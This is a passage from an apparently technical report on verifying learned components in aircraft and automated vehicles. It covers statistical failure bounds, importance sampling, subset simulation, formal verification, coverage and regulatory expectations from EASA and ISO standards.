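The bound is also easy to misuse. Two thousand video frames from 20 flights are closer to 20 independent draws than to 2,000, and 20 draws without a failure only bound the failure rate at about 14%. Runs that a search chose using feedback from earlier runs don't count toward the bound, so in a search with a population of 40, only the first 40 runs can count. If the tester drew those independently from real conditions and they all passed, they would support a bound of about 7%, however many generations followed.

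One failure in the 2,000 draws raises the bound to about 0.24%, and two raise it to 0.31%. If the developers then repair the fault, the tester can't delete the failure and keep the passes, because the passes came from the old version. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly warns, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), that if developers change the data or the training because of poor test results, the test set may no longer be valid and they may need a new, independent one.

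### Recovering a rate from targeted tests

Independent draws waste most of their runs on easy encounters. Importance sampling draws more of the dangerous ones and then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts in proportion to how much more or less often its scenario occurs in operation than in the tests:

estimated rate = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*).

The sum is over the scenarios *xᵢ* that failed, *f* is the probability of a scenario in operation, *q* is its probability in the tests, and *n* is the number of runs.

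In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out close to the car in one real encounter in 1,000, and the tester makes this happen in half of 1,000 runs:

| Encounter | Share in operation | Share in tests | Weight of a failure | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out close to the car | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 100 |
| All others | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

The estimated rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or one failure in 5,000 encounters. Plain random testing would have taken about half a million runs to produce as many failures.

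The estimate is also fragile because the bottom row carries most of the weight. A single failure there would add almost 0.2 percentage points and make the estimate 11 times as high. The 500 clean runs in that row only put an upper bound of about 0.6% on its failure rate, which is 30 times the whole estimate. The estimate of one in 5,000 is therefore credible only if the tester has other good reasons to think that ordinary encounters are safe, or tests many more of them.

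Importance sampling also requires the tester to know both probabilities. A genetic algorithm doesn't provide *q*, because the chance that it generates a given scenario depends on everything it generated before. Testers can't simply reweight the runs of a finished search, but they can use its failures to decide where to sample more densely and then draw new scenarios from a distribution they specify.

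Subset simulation, described in the previous section, does not require choosing *q*. It repeatedly samples around the most dangerous tenth of the scenarios. In each round, the safety margin that this tenth fall below becomes a limit. The method makes small random changes to these scenarios and rejects any change that brings the margin back above the limit. It is also less likely to accept a change that makes a scenario rarer. Once at least a tenth of the scenarios in a round are failures, the tester multiplies that round's share of failures by one tenth for each earlier round to estimate the failure rate.

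Suppose the limits after three rounds are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 metres, and 27% of the scenarios in the fourth set end in a collision. The estimated collision rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.27, or 0.027%, from about 4,000 runs. The acceptance rule distinguishes this method from a genetic algorithm, which would breed new scenarios from the same 100 regardless of how likely the new ones are.

Subset simulation, like ordinary search, can miss an isolated failure. If the detector misses a white van against a white wall, the scenarios around that one may all have large margins, so the first round will probably discard them. The final probability estimate will then leave out this kind of failure with no sign of the omission. The scenarios within a round also descend from the same 100, so the estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 independent runs.

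Both methods depend on a model of the operating conditions. Stefani and colleagues describe work by Höhndorf and colleagues that pairs subset simulation with vine copulas, which build a joint distribution of many parameters from relations between pairs. This stops the sampling from treating fog and strong wind as independent when they aren't. But each pair adds quantities that someone has to measure, and there is the least data for rare combinations, which matter most here.

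### Ruling out failures between the tests

Some requirements call for a stronger claim, that no scenario in the search space fails. A finite number of tests can support this claim if the safety margin cannot change too quickly. Suppose every parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the margin changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and every scenario lies within a distance *r* of a tested one. An untested scenario's margin is then at most *Lr* below that of its nearest test, so no scenario fails if the smallest tested margin is greater than *Lr*.

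With *L* = 4 metres and *r* = 0.05, *Lr* is 0.2 metres. If the worst tested margin is 0.35 metres, every scenario in the space has a margin of at least 0.15 metres. Unlike a statistical bound, this conclusion does not require an operating distribution and has no confidence level.

The cost lies in the number of tests. Measure distance by the parameter that differs most, so that the scenarios within 0.05 of a test form a small cube with sides of 0.1. Filling the whole space takes ten such cubes along each parameter:

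| Parameters | Tests needed | Time at ten seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 4 months |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | about 3,200 years |

A tester can do better by spacing the tests unevenly, because a test with margin *m* rules out failure within a distance *m*/*L*. With *L* = 4, a single test at the centre of the space with a margin above 2 metres would rule out failure everywhere, for any number of parameters. Tests need to be close together only where the car comes close to failing. But *L* has to allow for all the parameters changing at once, so it usually grows as parameters are added.

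The argument fails if no usable *L* exists, and there are several reasons to doubt that one exists for a learned component. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian only when the detector's confidence is at least 0.5. If slightly weaker light lowers the confidence from 0.51 to 0.49, the car doesn't brake, and the margin jumps from 1.5 metres to a collision. No finite *L* allows for such a jump. Parameters such as vehicle type also have no natural distance between their values. And if a simulator gives different results for identical runs, the margin changes even though the distance between the scenarios is zero.

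Conventional controllers can also change behaviour abruptly, but engineers can often find where in the code. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) that instructions essentially determine a conventional algorithm's behaviour, while data determine a learned one's. Engineers can inspect a network's weights, but the weights contain no readable list of the conditions at which its behaviour changes. Stefani and colleagues also note that a network can represent two nearby inputs very differently.

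Estimating *L* from the steepest change between neighbouring tests doesn't solve the problem. A narrow failure between two tests doesn't affect either result, so the estimate would be too low in the case the proof has to rule out. A conclusion based on an estimated *L* is therefore another surrogate prediction rather than a proof.

### Proofs about the network

Formal verification replaces the assumed limit with a calculation on the network itself. The calculation is meant to prove that an output meets a requirement for every input in a stated set.

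Consider a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes max(0, *a* − *b*), another computes max(0, *b* − *a*), and the output is 0.3 minus their sum. The output is required to stay above zero. A quick method that calculates each neuron's range separately finds that both lie between 0 and 0.2. From these ranges alone, the output could be as low as 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the method can't prove the requirement.

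But the two neurons can never both be positive. An exact method treats the cases separately. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second neuron gives zero and the output is at least 0.1. If *b* is larger, the first neuron gives zero and the output is again at least 0.1, so the requirement is true for all of the infinitely many inputs. Each neuron of this type can double the number of cases, so a network with 1,000 of them could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. Solvers can often rule out most cases early, but Stefani and colleagues still describe the size of deep networks as a common obstacle.

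Defining the set of inputs for a formal proof is often harder than doing the calculation. For an image network, it is easy to define all the images that differ from one photograph by at most a few brightness levels per pixel, but nobody has a formula for all the images of a child crossing a road at dusk. In the 2024 concept paper, EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness, but says that they appeared limited to local evaluations given the research at the time. A proof about small changes to one photograph covers more inputs than any test suite could, but nearly all of them look like that photograph.

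VerticalCAS is a better candidate for a proof because its five inputs have stated ranges. A proof could in principle cover the whole range of altitudes and speeds with all nine previous advisories, including the combinations that the coverage study left out. It would show what advice the network gives in each state. To show that the aircraft stay apart, engineers would also need a model of how pilots respond and how the aircraft move, and the proof would depend on that model's accuracy.

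EASA also expects developers to use formal methods or similar techniques after training, when they convert a network to run on aircraft hardware. If the conversion changes the network's behaviour, the earlier test results may not apply to the version that flies. Checking that the conversion preserved the required properties is a narrower task than proving the system safe, and it lets developers keep using those results.

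### What regulators and standards ask for

The second issue of EASA's concept paper sets out objectives and the evidence that EASA anticipates accepting for each. Several of them concern testing, and no single method in this report would satisfy them all:

| Evidence that EASA anticipates | Methods that could help to supply it |
|---|---|
| Test data that cover the whole ODD, with the necessary completeness and representativeness | Coverage measurement, random sampling from operating conditions |
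| Performance results that cover all pairs of ODD parameters | A pairwise suite |
| Stable outputs when inputs fluctuate, throughout the ODD and in edge and corner cases | Search, formal verification |
| Robustness in adverse conditions, including inputs from outside the expected distribution and adversarial inputs | Search, formal verification |
| Confirmation on test data of the predicted performance on new inputs | A fresh random sample |

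A complete data set needs rare combinations of conditions, but a representative one should contain them only as often as they occur, so testers will probably need separate sets unless they weight the results. A set that covers every pair of conditions can still miss failures that need three at once, like the aircraft detector's.

EASA leaves much of the method to the developer. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about a network. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* offers a grid for selecting methods to assess whether data are complete and representative. Stefani and colleagues write that in a joint report by EASA and Collins Aerospace, engineers looked at a plot to judge how well the data filled the subspaces of an ODD and used no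 numerical threshold.

These expectations are still changing. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no human present.

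In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how it connects to the safety assessment. The second question matters more for a search, because a list of 400 failures covers many edge cases but doesn't show how often the system will fail or how serious the consequences would be. EASA also wants the effort to match the risk, so a tool whose output people check independently may need much less evidence than one they rely on.

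For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation. Birkemeyer and Schaefer infer from the standard that a set of test scenarios should sufficiently cover the scenarios that can occur in the ODD and help to minimise the hazardous ones. They criticise the standard for not defining sufficient coverage or explaining how to judge a set of scenarios.

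A review of 150 articles found no method that met the requirements for both hazardous scenarios and coverage, although search helps with hazardous scenarios and combinatorial testing helps with coverage. The reviewers then combined the two ideas on a simulated cruise control with 152 trillion possible scenarios, and measured how many of 62 planted faults each test suite exposed. Random suites matched pairwise suites in the median number of faults exposed, but their results varied more from suite to suite. That variation is a drawback for a developer who will build only one suite and has to defend it. However, the planted faults were in ordinary software, not in a learned component.

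ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Training slides from the safety consultancy exida (2025) list its clauses on assurance arguments, safety requirements, verification and validation, safety analysis, and measures during operation. Developers have to set requirements for their data sets, analyse the data sets for safety and verify them. exida says it can be unclear how to meet these requirements, and recommends finding the factors that most affect a model and checking that the training and test data cover their full range. A search can help find those factors, since conditions shared by the failures it finds are good candidates.

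### What a covered bin adds

All these documents ask for some form of coverage. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a bin counts as covered even if the system gave bad advice there. They warn against reading a full coverage table as proof of safe behaviour, a mistake an assessor could easily make.

They explain the gap with Jeffrey Voas's model from ordinary software testing. A test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's state, and the disturbance reaches an output that someone checks. Suppose the network gives wrong advice in 10% of a bin, and wrong advice leads to a visible near miss one time in five. A random test in that bin then has a 2% chance of revealing the fault, and the tester would need about 150 tests for a 95% chance, even though the bin's coverage figure is 100% after the first test.

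Checking the advice directly, instead of waiting for a near miss, would raise the chance to 10% and cut the number of tests needed to 29. A stricter oracle can therefore strengthen the evidence more than smaller bins can. But it requires a rule for what counts as good advice in every state, and that rule may be as hard to write as the system was to design.

Filling every bin also gives a one-in-a-million encounter the same weight as a daily one. Stefani and colleagues would allow engineers to drop very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees. This makes the work feasible, but engineers then need a model of operating conditions, which strict coverage did not require.

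### A safety argument that matches the evidence

An honest safety argument makes narrow claims and attaches each to evidence that can support it. For an invented version of the valet-parking system, it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The new version no longer has the late-braking fault | The old failures pass in repeated runs, and new searches around them find none | The retraining moved the fault elsewhere |
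| The car comes too close in fewer than 0.1% of crossings, with 95% confidence | 3,000 new random draws without a failure | The recorded car parks differ from those where the car will operate |
| Large remaining weaknesses are unlikely | Five searches found nothing, and the same set-up exposed 18 of 20 planted faults | Real faults are unlike the planted ones |
| No pair of listed conditions is untested | A pairwise suite, with a reason for each excluded pair | An important condition is missing from the list |

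Every row also depends on the simulator. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of low-fidelity passes in a better simulator, 20% of those in the emergency-braking scenario failed. A failure-rate bound of 0.1% from the low-fidelity simulator would not have been valid for the better one. Testers therefore need to repeat some passes as well as some failures on real equipment, and they should loosen the claimed bound if the results disagree with the simulator's.

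The searches and the random draws support different claims, so the tester shouldn't pool them. Adding 5,000 search runs to 3,000 random draws would not tighten the bound. The random draws also need to come last, because if developers look at them, change the system and draw again until a set passes, the final clean set is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

The developer can restrict the system to conditions the evidence covers instead of making a claim the evidence does not support. If nobody has tested the detector in heavy rain, the developer can disable self-parking in heavy rain, provided the car can reliably detect such rain. Once the system is in service, monitoring can check the assumptions, and EASA suggests that authorities ask how operators will detect falling performance and changes in the data. In the importance sampling example, the estimate assumed that pedestrians step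 out close to the car in one encounter in 1,000. If the rate in the logs is one in 200, the estimated failure rate for the same car rises from one in 5,000 to one in 1,000.
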